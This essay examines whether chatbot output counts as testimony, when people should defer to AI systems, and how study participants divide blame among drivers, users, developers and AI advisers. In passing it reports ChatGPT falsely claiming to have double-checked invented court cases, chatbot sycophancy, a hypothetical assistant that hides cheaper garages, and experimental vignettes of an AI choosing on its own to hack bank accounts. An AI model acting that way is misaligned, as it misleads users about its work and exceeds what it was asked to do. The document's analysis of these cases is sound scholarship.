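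It is easy to determine whether someone takes a source at face value, but this doesn't always show why he believes it. A driver who has tested his obstacle detector for a year may take "forty metres" at face value. On Iizuka's scheme he regards the detector as a testifier, although he believes it for the same reason he believes a tape measure. Conversely, someone whose honest friend always says "five minutes" and takes fifteen will correct her estimate but still trust her to say what she thinks. It seems better to classify beliefs by the user's reason for accepting the output, and to treat any corrections separately.

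### Do the usual ways of judging a source still work?

Magnus describes five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some extent.

People believe established sources because of their authority, but Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of what people write and no separate model of what they write about. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers who had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked, although it had no access to a legal database.

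Magnus considers the objection that training on text can produce a model of something other than text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and found good evidence that it represented the state of the board. Magnus replies that their model saw only games, whereas a chatbot's choice of move might also reflect what it has absorbed about Shakespeare's *Othello*. He gives a reason to expect errors but largely concedes the objection. How often chatbots make errors is then an empirical question, and the answer may have changed a lot since 2023. A chatbot that can search a legal database also has a better basis for reporting that a case exists, though the user needs to know that it actually searched.

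Writing style is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot than in a person. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language of a subject along with its content. Chatbots learn to write like experts whether or not the content is right.

People also ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus thinks that with chatbots this test can justify rejecting a claim but not accepting one. When asked about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone could reject from the thesis's name alone. But a plausible answer may still be a guess, and a chatbot doesn't reliably mark its guesses as guesses.

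Fourth, someone can test a source on what he already knows and then trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the questioner's does. But the version of ChatGPT that Magnus used through 2023 gave good answers about a much-discussed argument closely related to the thesis, and terrible ones about the thesis itself. The two topics looked similar to the user, but far fewer texts mentioned the thesis. Calibration might still work if the user tests the chatbot on topics as obscure as the one he wants to know about.

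Finally, he can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, which makes sense if they learned from much the same texts and share errors. If he also consults traditional sources, he may not need the chatbot.

One good answer is that some things are hard to find but easy to check. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors but got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. She didn't have to believe the output for it to be useful, as long as a doctor could test it. Magnus objects that people who use chatbots for ideas or drafts must still either believe the result or check it. That is true, but checking an idea that nobody had found in years may take only minutes.

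Magnus's argument is also a problem for Iizuka. Users can correct for a quirk only while it lasts, and companies can change a chatbot without telling them. A translator who has learned to replace the word for losing a battle may spoil sentences that an update has already fixed. Users therefore have to keep checking whether a chatbot's quirks are stable.

### Testimony without a human-like speaker

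Some philosophers would rather change the concept of testimony than exclude machines from it. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) defends AI testimony and uses a "deceptive argument" to reject "quasi-testimony", Freiman's category between human speech and instrument readings.

Billy Wheeler had already made a case for machine testimony in 2020. As Iizuka explains, Wheeler counts something as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. A testifier doesn't need beliefs or a sense of responsibility, and people can form justified beliefs from its testimony if it is reliable. Humans can also pass on knowledge without believing it, as when a tour guide privately doubts the official date of a castle but always recites it correctly.

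Wheeler's test picks out something important. If a manufacturer has trained a car assistant to recommend its own garages and leave out cheaper ones nearby, the driver should ask what the assistant has omitted, as he would with a salesman. The question makes sense whether or not the assistant has a mind. But the assistant's ability to deceive gives him no reason to believe it. Any belief has to rest on its reliability on the matter, so calling its output testimony gives him one more thing to check but no further reason to believe it.

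### Keeping the concept as a model

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Bell (2026) argues that revising concepts does little to settle when people should rely on AI. A new definition may even exclude interesting cases. Freiman, for example, defines "AI-testimony" as coming from a process in which no human is directly involved. Suppose a student has several chatbots each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the best one. Her professor realises that a chatbot wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony, because the student chose it.

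Bell proposes to leave the concept of testimony as it is and use human speakers as a model of AI systems, much as scientists use models of things they can't study directly. Bell adapts three conditions from the philosopher Mary Hesse for extending a conclusion about the speaker to the system. The speaker and the system must have similar observable features, those features must explain why the conclusion holds for the speaker, and no known difference may stop that explanation from applying to the system.

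Amber Ross asks when people may defer to an AI system whose workings they can't follow. They already defer to human experts if they haven't done the expert's reasoning, couldn't do it and can't assess the evidence. For AI, Ross requires that no person or transparent system has done the task on the same scale, that transparent systems can't practically do it, and that nobody can explain the AI system in the time available. If the first condition for experts were carried over literally, it would require only that no person or transparent system had done the task, and people could then defer to AI on easy tasks that nobody had bothered to do.

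Bell argues that using a speaker as a model doesn't treat machines as people, because it doesn't attribute a mind to the system and the third condition rules out conclusions that depend on the system having one. Bell accepts that the method is less suited to questions about how a system is built, such as how its training affects whether people should believe it.

The method is useful as long as people take the third condition seriously, and Bell seems to apply it too generously to a system's track record. The thesis suggests that people can choose between two AI systems partly by comparing their records, as they would with two experts, and lists track record as a feature the two cases share. But a human expert's accuracy on one question is usually a good guide to their accuracy on the next, whereas Magnus's example shows that a chatbot's accuracy can change quickly between questions that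 look alike. An expert and a chatbot with the same 95% record can therefore warrant different amounts of trust.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

Even someone with good reason to believe a system still has to decide what to do with his own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses this using the idea of an *epistemic authority*, someone who is much better placed than another person to find out the truth in some area and is able and prepared to help. Authority in this sense is relative, so a medical student can be an authority for her grandfather without being one for her professor.

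Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be authorities too. As Bell reports, Hauswald defines an authority as something that indicates the truth so strongly that people should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. The objection shows that the definition is far from ordinary usage, but someone who wants to know the tree's age should still believe the rings rather than his own guess.

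*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) holds that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise and that their accuracy does not oblige people to rely on them. Someone can accept the first claim without the second. A thermometer is not an expert, but a parent who ignores one and guesses a child's temperature by touch is making a mistake.

### Preemption and its critics

*Preemption* means letting an authority's verdict replace your own reasons instead of adding to them. Linda Zagzebski defended it for human authorities, and Lange calls the corresponding view of AI systems "AI Preemptionism". The main argument is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate.

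Suppose an AI system classifies 95% of scans correctly and a doctor 70%. Each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of scans, and the system will be right in about 89% of those disagreements. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right 95% of the time. If she overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, picked at random, she will be right just under 89% of the time.

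The argument doesn't show that the doctor's opinion is worthless. For estimates such as distances, the reliability rule often gives some weight to the less accurate person, and the combined estimate is better than either one alone. For yes-or-no questions like these, under the same rule, the doctor should follow the system every time unless she knows something that makes a particular scan different. So weighing all the evidence correctly should do at least as well as preemption. Defenders of preemption can reply that people rarely weigh evidence correctly and usually give their own opinions too much weight. This is a good practical argument for preemption when people can't tell which of their disagreements with the system are worth taking seriously.

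Lange describes three objections to preemption and thinks AI makes each one stronger. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. An AI system's success can lead the user to assume that it has, and its reasoning is usually too opaque for them to check.

Second, preemption can keep people trusting a bad authority, because they give up the reasons that might have made them doubt it. A human authority may hesitate or contradict herself, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. That fits a system that only outputs "tumour" or "no tumour", but it is too strong for chatbots, which can contradict themselves within a few lines. Weighing all the evidence instead won't help much if most of it comes from the same bad source.

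Third, someone who drops their own reasons may get no new ones in return. A human expert can usually give a doctor at least part of an explanation. If an opaque system gives her only a diagnosis, she may end up with a more accurate belief but understand it less.

### Weighing the total evidence

Lange proposes to treat an authority's output as a strong reason that adds to the user's own reasons, which makes it a *total-evidence view*. The user should normally defer, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

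1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is close to preemption with exceptions. If none of the four situations applies, the user defers, and his own opinion makes no difference. The fourth situation matters most, because there his own knowledge can change the answer.

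Suppose a driver's AI assistant lists a lane over a small bridge as open. It uses the council's closure notices, which are a few hours old, and its "open" listings for the lane are right 95% of the time. But the driver has just seen that the river has flooded a field upstream. He knows from years of driving this way that the field is under water about 80% of the time when the lane is closed, but only 4% of the time when it is open.

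Out of 1,000 occasions when the assistant lists the lane as open, the lane is open on 950 and closed on 50. If the assistant's errors are otherwise unrelated to the flooding, the field is flooded on 38 of the 950 open occasions and 40 of the 50 closed ones. The lane is therefore closed on 40 of the 78 occasions when the field is flooded, or about 51%. Under strict preemption, the driver would still put the chance of a closure at 5%. He would do better to take the main road, even though the assistant is right far more often than he would be without it. If the field had been dry, his knowledge would have supported the assistant by lowering the chance of a closure to about 1%.

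The result depends on the assistant having no information about the river. If it already used a gauge upstream, it would have listed the lane as closed on most flooded days, and when it still listed the lane as open, the flood would be much weaker evidence that the lane was closed. So the driver needs to know what information the assistant uses. A vague feeling that the lane is risky isn't evidence that the assistant has missed something.

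Lange suggests that users can also give the system their evidence and ask again. This works well if the system reassesses the question. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, so the driver may only hear his own opinion repeated. He would learn more by asking how flooding affects the lane than by saying that it must be closed.

Lange also expects the total-evidence view to keep experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert to the system's mistakes. This is doubtful. A doctor who defers by default and only looks out for the four situations may read very few scans herself, and after a few years she may no longer notice when something is wrong. She would stay in practice if she made her own diagnosis before seeing the system's, but Lange's rule doesn't require that.

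### What the user has to check

Testimony and instrument readings call for different checks:

| | Taken as testimony | Taken as an instrument reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before relying on the source | Does she know the subject, and does she have a reason to mislead? | Has anyone tested this version on similar cases? |
| When the answer arrives | Did she understand the question, and how sure is she? | Are conditions within the tested range, and does the reading need correcting? |
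| After an error | Was she careless, dishonest or just unlucky? | What caused the fault, and has a new test shown that it is gone? |

Chatbot users should start by checking a chatbot as they would an instrument. People often believe a stranger's directions without checking her record, and on the assurance view they are entitled to. A chatbot gives no assurance of its own, so users don't have the same entitlement to believe it. A company might guarantee its chatbot's answers, but then users would be relying on the company's word, and who is accountable for a mistake is a separate question.

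Some of the checks for testimony still apply. A chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can misread a question, so it is worth checking which question it has answered. Its developers' motives may influence what it recommends, although it has no motives of its own in the ordinary sense. Asking how sure it is helps only if someone has tested whether its confident answers are more often right than its hesitant ones.

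Users need to know which questions an AI system is good at and what information it lacks, whether they treat its output as testimony or as an instrument reading. They should also consult a second, independent source when a mistake would be serious, and can be less careful when it wouldn't.

Relying on even a pure instrument usually requires some trust in people. Most drivers have never measured their obstacle detector's accuracy. They believe the detector because a manufacturer, a garage or a magazine told them it works, so they should find out who tested it and whether the testers were also selling it.

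## Whom do people hold responsible when an AI system advised the decision?

Someone can have good reason to believe an AI system's advice and still crash after following it. Other people will then want to know whose fault it was. People seldom blame a clock or a thermometer, but in experiments they hold AI advisers more responsible than such instruments, especially when the outcome is good, although they also describe the advisers as tools.

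### A driver in the fog

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested two hypotheses about how people assign responsibility when a driver uses an AI that only informs or recommends. If people see the AI as another agent contributing to the decision, they should hold it partly responsible and hold the driver less responsible than if the AI were not involved. If they see it as a mere tool, they should assign it the same share of responsibility whether it was working or switched off. They should also hold the driver at least as responsible as a driver without it, because a better-informed driver has less excuse.

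Participants read a short story about a driver called Alex, whose new car has an AI assistant that scans the surroundings by radar and tells him which way to swerve. Depending on the version, the assistant either speaks or vibrates one side of the steering wheel. Alex comes to a stop sign in thick fog. The assistant warns him, and he follows its advice and brakes. In one version he avoids a car that has priority, and in another he hits it anyway. In the comparison versions, Alex knows that a wiring fault has disabled the assistant, and he brakes on instinct.

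Each of 746 people read one version, then used sliders from −100 ("completely disagree") to 100 ("completely agree") to judge whether Alex and the assistant were responsible for the accident, or for avoiding it.

| Outcome | Driver's rating with the AI working, compared with not working | AI's rating when working, compared with not working | AI compared with driver when the AI was working |
|---|---|---|---|
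| Crash | 28 points lower | 47 points higher | 68 points lower |
| Crash avoided | 43 points lower | 137 points higher | 14 points higher |

Responsibility seems to move from the driver to the AI, as the first hypothesis predicts. After a crash, people rated the working assistant 47 points higher than the broken one, which wasn't on, but on average they still disagreed that the working assistant was responsible. When there was no crash, they rated the broken assistant 165 points below Alex. Alex's average can't exceed 100, so the assistant's was −65 at most. After a crash, the broken assistant's average was about 4 points higher, so the working one's was at most −65 + 4 + 47, or −14.

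### The comparison with fog lights

In a second experiment, 194 people read about a crash in a car without AI. Longin and colleagues call this a comparison with a mechanical warning system, but the full wording in Longin's dissertation shows that the device was a set of very bright fog lights. The lights either worked, so that Alex saw the outline of the other car and braked, or had a wiring fault.

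When the lights worked, people rated Alex 17 points less responsible for the crash and the lights 14 points less, so responsibility did not move from Alex to the lights. Neither change was significant in the main analysis, though the 95% intervals around both averages exclude zero.

So people may have held Alex less responsible when he had working fog lights too, perhaps because a driver who uses good equipment has done more to avoid a crash. The AI lowered his rating by 11 points more than the lights did, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratings of the devices themselves differed much more, as the AI's rose by 47 points and the lights' didn't rise at all. The experiments give good evidence that people treat the AI assistant and the fog lights differently, but weak evidence that only AI makes people hold the driver less responsible.

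They also don't show which feature of the AI matters. The assistant detected the danger, interpreted it and recommended a response, which Alex followed, while the fog lights did none of this and left him to see the car for himself. A bumper sensor that sounds a tone would have been a closer match. Longin and colleagues also recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to read about AI or fog lights, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

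### More credit than blame

The working assistant's rating was 86 points higher when Alex avoided the crash than when he didn't, while Alex's differed by only 3 points.

Longin and colleagues suggest that people may judge AI advisers as they judge human ones. In 2015, Mauricio Palmeira and colleagues found that human advisers also get more credit for success than blame for failure. In hindsight a good outcome looks predictable, so the adviser seems to have been in control of it. Or people may apply a stricter standard after harm. They may look for someone who intended the harm or should have known better, and an AI doesn't seem to fit either description.

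The story itself suggests a simpler explanation. In both versions, the assistant warned Alex and he braked. The warning helps explain why he avoided the other car in one version, but not why he hit it in the other. A passenger who shouted in time would likewise deserve credit if Alex avoided the car and little blame if he hit it. Alex was driving both times, so it makes sense that his rating hardly changed.

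To test whether people credit an AI more readily than they blame it, researchers would need a story in which the AI makes things worse, for example by missing the other car or telling Alex to swerve into it. They should also assign people to the good and bad outcomes at random. Longin and colleagues ran the crash stories with 388 people and the others with 358 in a separate stage, though a difference of 86 points is probably too large to result from the lack of random assignment.

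Participants assigned responsibility the same way whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel. This counts against the idea that people hold an AI responsible because it communicates like a human. However, participants only read about the voice and didn't hear it. Both versions also called the system an "AI assistant" and had it tell Alex what to do. A real voice in a real car might have had more effect.

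### When the AI chooses the means

Alex's assistant had one narrow job, but Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied systems that do more in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the first of five experiments, 50 people read that a user had asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. The AI got 80 for causality and 78 for blame, while the user got 42 and 45.

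Two further experiments varied who chose what, and then swapped the roles of human and AI:

| What happened | Causality: human | Causality: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank, and it did | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
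| The AI told the human to hack the bank, and he did | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

In the second experiment, participants judged the AI more blameworthy than the user once the AI chose the illegal means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. Carro and Lagnado interpret the results as an effect of autonomy, but the user's request also changed, from a crime in the first row to something innocent in the second. The AI may have received more blame in the second row partly because nobody else had chosen to break the law.

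The role swap shows that people don't judge humans and AI by quite the same standard. An AI that hacked the bank on explicit instructions received a blame rating of 47, while a human who did so received 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could have refused. When each chose the hacking independently, the human still received more blame than the AI, but the gap was smaller (94 to 74).

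The fourth row comes closest to a case of bad advice. The AI only told a person what to do and touched no bank account itself, yet it got 57 for blame, compared with 26 when it gave the harmless instruction in the last row. People therefore seem quite willing to blame an AI for what it tells someone to do, while also blaming the person who does it. They rated the two separately, so they could blame both.

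### The developer, and an AI in two parts

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the user asked for the hacking, and the developer had released the system to beat its competitors despite finding in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. People rated the user's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. They thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm, although it had acted long before the theft.

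In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had either ignored the test results or not done enough testing. People judged that the developer and the AI had caused the outcome about equally. They judged the developer much the same for either testing failure.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing the developer reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user, but not to the AI. In the second version, the user's causality rating was 38, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment. However, only the earlier story mentioned that he wanted the money for a political campaign. In the first experiment, which mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer, his rating was 42, so by that comparison the developer's presence made little difference. But the new story also had him go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his rating and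 may have partly hidden the developer's effect.

The last experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and the user's at 28. The user's rating was 50 when the story described a single AI. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility over however many contributors they see. If so, a company or a lawyer could change how much blame a user gets by describing the same system as one AI or as two components.

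### An AI colleague instead of a human one

People held Alex less responsible with a working AI than without one, but that doesn't show how an AI compares with a human partner. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with a partner, either an AI system or a human colleague. The team made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the person's).

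| Participant's position | People | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the team, discrimination | 302 | 48 | 41 |
| Observer, clerical error | 602, shared with a more serious error | 65 | 54 |
| Member of the team, irresponsible lending | 296 | 59 | 48 |
| Observer, discrimination | 601, shared with the row below | 64 | 55 |
| Member of the team, discrimination | 601, shared with the row above | 56 | 45 |

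The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points larger with an AI partner in every comparison. This held even when participants imagined being the human, and so had a reason to pass the blame on. In the first experiment, though, they gave the AI slightly more than half.

These results are consistent with those about Alex. People held him less responsible than an unaided driver, and held the loan officers more responsible than officers who worked with another person. Together, the results suggest that people hold someone most responsible when he decides alone, less when an AI helps and least when a person helps. If so, people would have held Alex even less responsible if a passenger had shouted the warning. This ranking is only a reasonable guess, because the stories and scales were so different and no participant in either set of experiments judged all three cases.

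Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people hold the human more responsible because they think the AI had less freedom to decide. In their second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a bit under half of the difference in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have rated the human as freer because they had just blamed him.

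### Punishing with real money

Rating someone costs no money, and people may behave differently when their judgments have consequences. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), real decision-makers acted selfishly or generously after reading advice from an AI or a person, or without any advice. Other participants could then give up some of their own money to punish them.

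People punished generous behaviour very little and selfish behaviour much more. Compared with someone who had been selfish without receiving any advice, they were more lenient with someone who had been selfish after advice to be selfish, and harsher with someone who had ignored advice to be generous. This makes sense if a person's response to advice reveals something about their character. Someone who ignores advice to be generous has deliberately chosen to be selfish, whereas someone who follows selfish advice may just be weak.

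Leib and colleagues expected selfish advice to be a better excuse when it came from a human, because a human adviser can take more of the responsibility. People did hold selfish decision-makers more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, but they didn't punish them differently. The money people spent on punishment depended on what the advice recommended and apparently not on whether it came from an AI or a person.

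### Professionals who follow or reject the advice

Professionals have a duty to exercise their own judgement, so it is harder for them to blame an adviser. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers whom US courts have fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated material. The lawyers were at fault for failing to check the material, and they would have been equally at fault if a careless human assistant had made it up.

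A doctor can be blamed for rejecting an AI system's advice as well as for following it. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. People judged the doctor more favourably for giving the standard dose and for following the AI. The doctor could do both only when the AI recommended the standard dose, so rejecting advice to give an unusual dose protected him less than accepting advice to give the standard one.

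In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the problem than if the AI had missed it too, which resembles the harsher punishment for ignoring good advice. The difference is partly fair, since the radiologist dismissed a warning. But jurors see only the case in which the AI was right. If most of its alerts are false alarms, dismissing this one may have been reasonable, and jurors can't judge that without knowing how often the AI is wrong.

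AI doesn't always change how people judge a medical decision. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study by Helen Qiao, Sonja Belkin and David Lagnado in which people assigned fairly similar causality and blame to AI and human agents in mental health care.

### Why hold a tool responsible?

One explanation is that people think counterfactually, holding something responsible because the harm would not have happened without it, but this can't be all they consider. When the user told the AI to hack the bank, people thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI, yet they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. They may instead consider whether each could have acted differently. That fits the finding that a human who hacks on instructions gets far more blame than an AI that does the same.

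The word "AI" alone can't explain the ratings either, because an AI's blame ranged from 26 to 78 depending on what it did. The word may still affect the ratings, but comparing the AI with fog lights can't show how much, because the device changed along with the word. A better test would give everyone the same story about a radar that detects a car and sounds a tone, but call the radar an AI system for half of them and a distance sensor for the rest.

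Longin and colleagues' title suggests that perceived intelligence is the cause, but their reported analyses don't test how intelligent people thought the assistant was. Intelligence is also different from having a mind in a fuller sense, and Nyilasy and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's mind did not explain their results. The evidence for perceived freedom to decide is stronger, but blame did not rise steadily with the AI's freedom. It rose when the AI chose the crime and then levelled off, so people may care more about who made the harmful choice than about how autonomous the system is.

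A wish to excuse the human is the least convincing general explanation. Alex needed no excuse when he avoided the crash, yet the AI's rating rose most and his fell most in that case. People who imagined being the loan officer also took more of the blame when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. The wish could still play a part when someone sympathetic has caused harm and no other person can share the blame.

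People may also see less of a contradiction here than researchers do. They say that faulty brakes were responsible for a crash, or that a smoke alarm saved a family, without thinking of either as an agent. That could explain why Longin's participants called the assistant a tool and still gave it credit. They also praised it, which goes beyond saying it made a difference, but people might praise a good smoke alarm too. Longin and colleagues included the fog lights only in a scenario that ended in a crash. If people gave nearly as much credit to lights that had saved Alex, most of the AI's 137 points would come from the good outcome and not from its being an AI.

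## Who should answer for a decision that an AI system helped to make?

When people say faulty brakes were responsible for a crash, they usually mean only that the brakes caused it. The victims will also want to know whether anyone deserves blame, who will explain what went wrong and who will pay. These questions can have different answers, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Four senses of "responsible"

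Suppose the assistant wrongly warns of an obstacle on the left and tells the driver to swerve right. He does, and hits a parked van.

*Causal contribution* means making a difference to what happened. The assistant contributed to the crash because the driver would otherwise have gone straight on. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or credit. It usually requires that someone knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted differently. *Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to people who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes this definition from Mark Bovens, who applied it to public officials. *Legal liability* is a duty in law to compensate a victim or accept a penalty.

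The assistant's contribution was only causal. It doesn't understand why hitting a van is bad, has no duty to explain itself to the van's owner, and has no money to pay for the repairs.

People can also be responsible in one sense without the others. An insurer pays for a crash it did nothing to cause. A transport minister may have to explain to parliament why a bridge collapsed, even if engineers built it before she was born. And a driver who reads messages for a mile deserves blame even if he causes no harm.

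Accountability is easy to overlook when nobody has done anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to her patient because it came from an opaque AI system. The diagnosis may be correct and the doctor's trust in the system may be reasonable, but the patient still doesn't get the explanation a doctor normally owes.

### The responsibility gap

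In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for its normal operation and the manufacturer answers for defects.
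3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise it closely enough to step in, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate how responsibility normally passes from maker to user. If someone uses a candle in the ordinary way and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

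A lift that learns doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines one that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It had to learn by trial and error, so occasional errors were part of how it worked, not a defect.

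Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't avoid the problem if that person can't check the AI system's advice, because they then have little real control. Matthias describes a system that detects lung cancer in microscope images and is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to confirm every result, nobody would need the system. A driver in fog is in much the same position when his AI assistant reports something he can't see.

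The weakest step is from being unable to predict a particular error to not being responsible for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer has sold 200,000 cars, each driven 15,000 kilometres a year, and that the assistant wrongly tells drivers to swerve once every 100,000 kilometres. The manufacturer can't know where or when this will happen, but it can expect about 30,000 false instructions a year. If one in a thousand ends in a crash, it can expect about 30 crashes a year, which is enough information to decide whether to sell the assistant.

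Matthias considers statistics of this kind and dismisses them because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people can be responsible without knowing exactly what will go wrong, as someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for injuries without knowing who will be hit. Matthias grants in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He regards this as a separate point, but it is probably the main one for most victims.

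The remaining gap is harm that reasonable testing, warnings and limits would not have prevented. Matthias's example of a robot dog shows how much these precautions can prevent. The dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops round a flat and injures a child. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the galloping, but anyone who lets a robot change its gait near children can foresee that it might move too fast, and can cap its speed.

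Many of today's systems also fit the argument less well than the lift does, because their makers finish training the model before release and change it only through updates. These systems can still be unpredictable, since nobody can test every situation or work out from the model's numbers what it will do. But the maker chooses when to update the system and can test each version first.

### Do the people around the machine fill the gap?

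The philosopher Sven Nyholm replies that machines like these don't act independently. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, he grants that an automated car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but points out that people choose its destination, write its rules and can stop or change it. He compares the car to a child who rakes leaves because a parent asked her to, while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are doing it together. If an adult gets a child to hold the gun in a bank robbery, the adult is responsible, because he started and supervised the robbery and is a fully responsible agent.

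On this view, someone is nearly always responsible, but it can be hard to find out who. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can take over or stop it, whose driving preferences it follows, who can best monitor what it does, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles matter too.

For the assistant that reported an obstacle that wasn't there, some of the answers point to the driver and others to the manufacturer. The driver could have ignored the instruction. But the manufacturer chose how readily the assistant gives such instructions, knows roughly how it works and, if it collects data from its cars, can best tell how often it is wrong. Nyholm admits that cases like this, where the traveller chooses the destination and a company determines how the car gets there, are very difficult, and he doesn't try to settle them.

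Margaryan would reject the word "collaboration", but Nyholm's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because people would also be responsible if the system were a mere tool. The bank robbery comparison is a bigger problem, because the adult wants the bank robbed, whereas nobody wants the driver to hit the van. A closer comparison would be a child who is raking leaves and suddenly throws the rake through a neighbour's window. Whether the parent deserves blame depends on whether he could have foreseen this, and Matthias says people can't foresee what learning machines will do. Nyholm's questions help identify who might be responsible, but that person may still have a good excuse.

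Others accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, but don't find this new or alarming. In an argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think we can accept the same with AI if its makers have reduced failures as far as technology allows and kept the risk to each person as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers have had a long time to work out what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, its programmers and its users.

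*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further and denies that technology creates such a gap. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. Even if he is right, a victim may be no better off when each of these people sends her to the next. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that society should sometimes welcome a gap. A machine could, for example, spare a doctor the burden of choosing which of two patients gets the last bed. A system that only gives advice offers less relief, because the doctor still has to decide whether to follow it.

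Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides focus too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of gap: in blame, in people's ability to explain their decisions to one another, in public bodies' accountability to citizens, and in *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm. Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Another is a contractor's choice not to explain its software. In some US states, for example, private contractors couldn't or wouldn't say why their software had made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits.

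Closing one gap can also leave another open. If an insurer pays for the van the next day, its owner is compensated, but the manufacturer may never have to explain why the assistant detected an obstacle, and the same thing may happen to somebody else.

### Blaming whoever was closest

A person can also get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed for the failures of a system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

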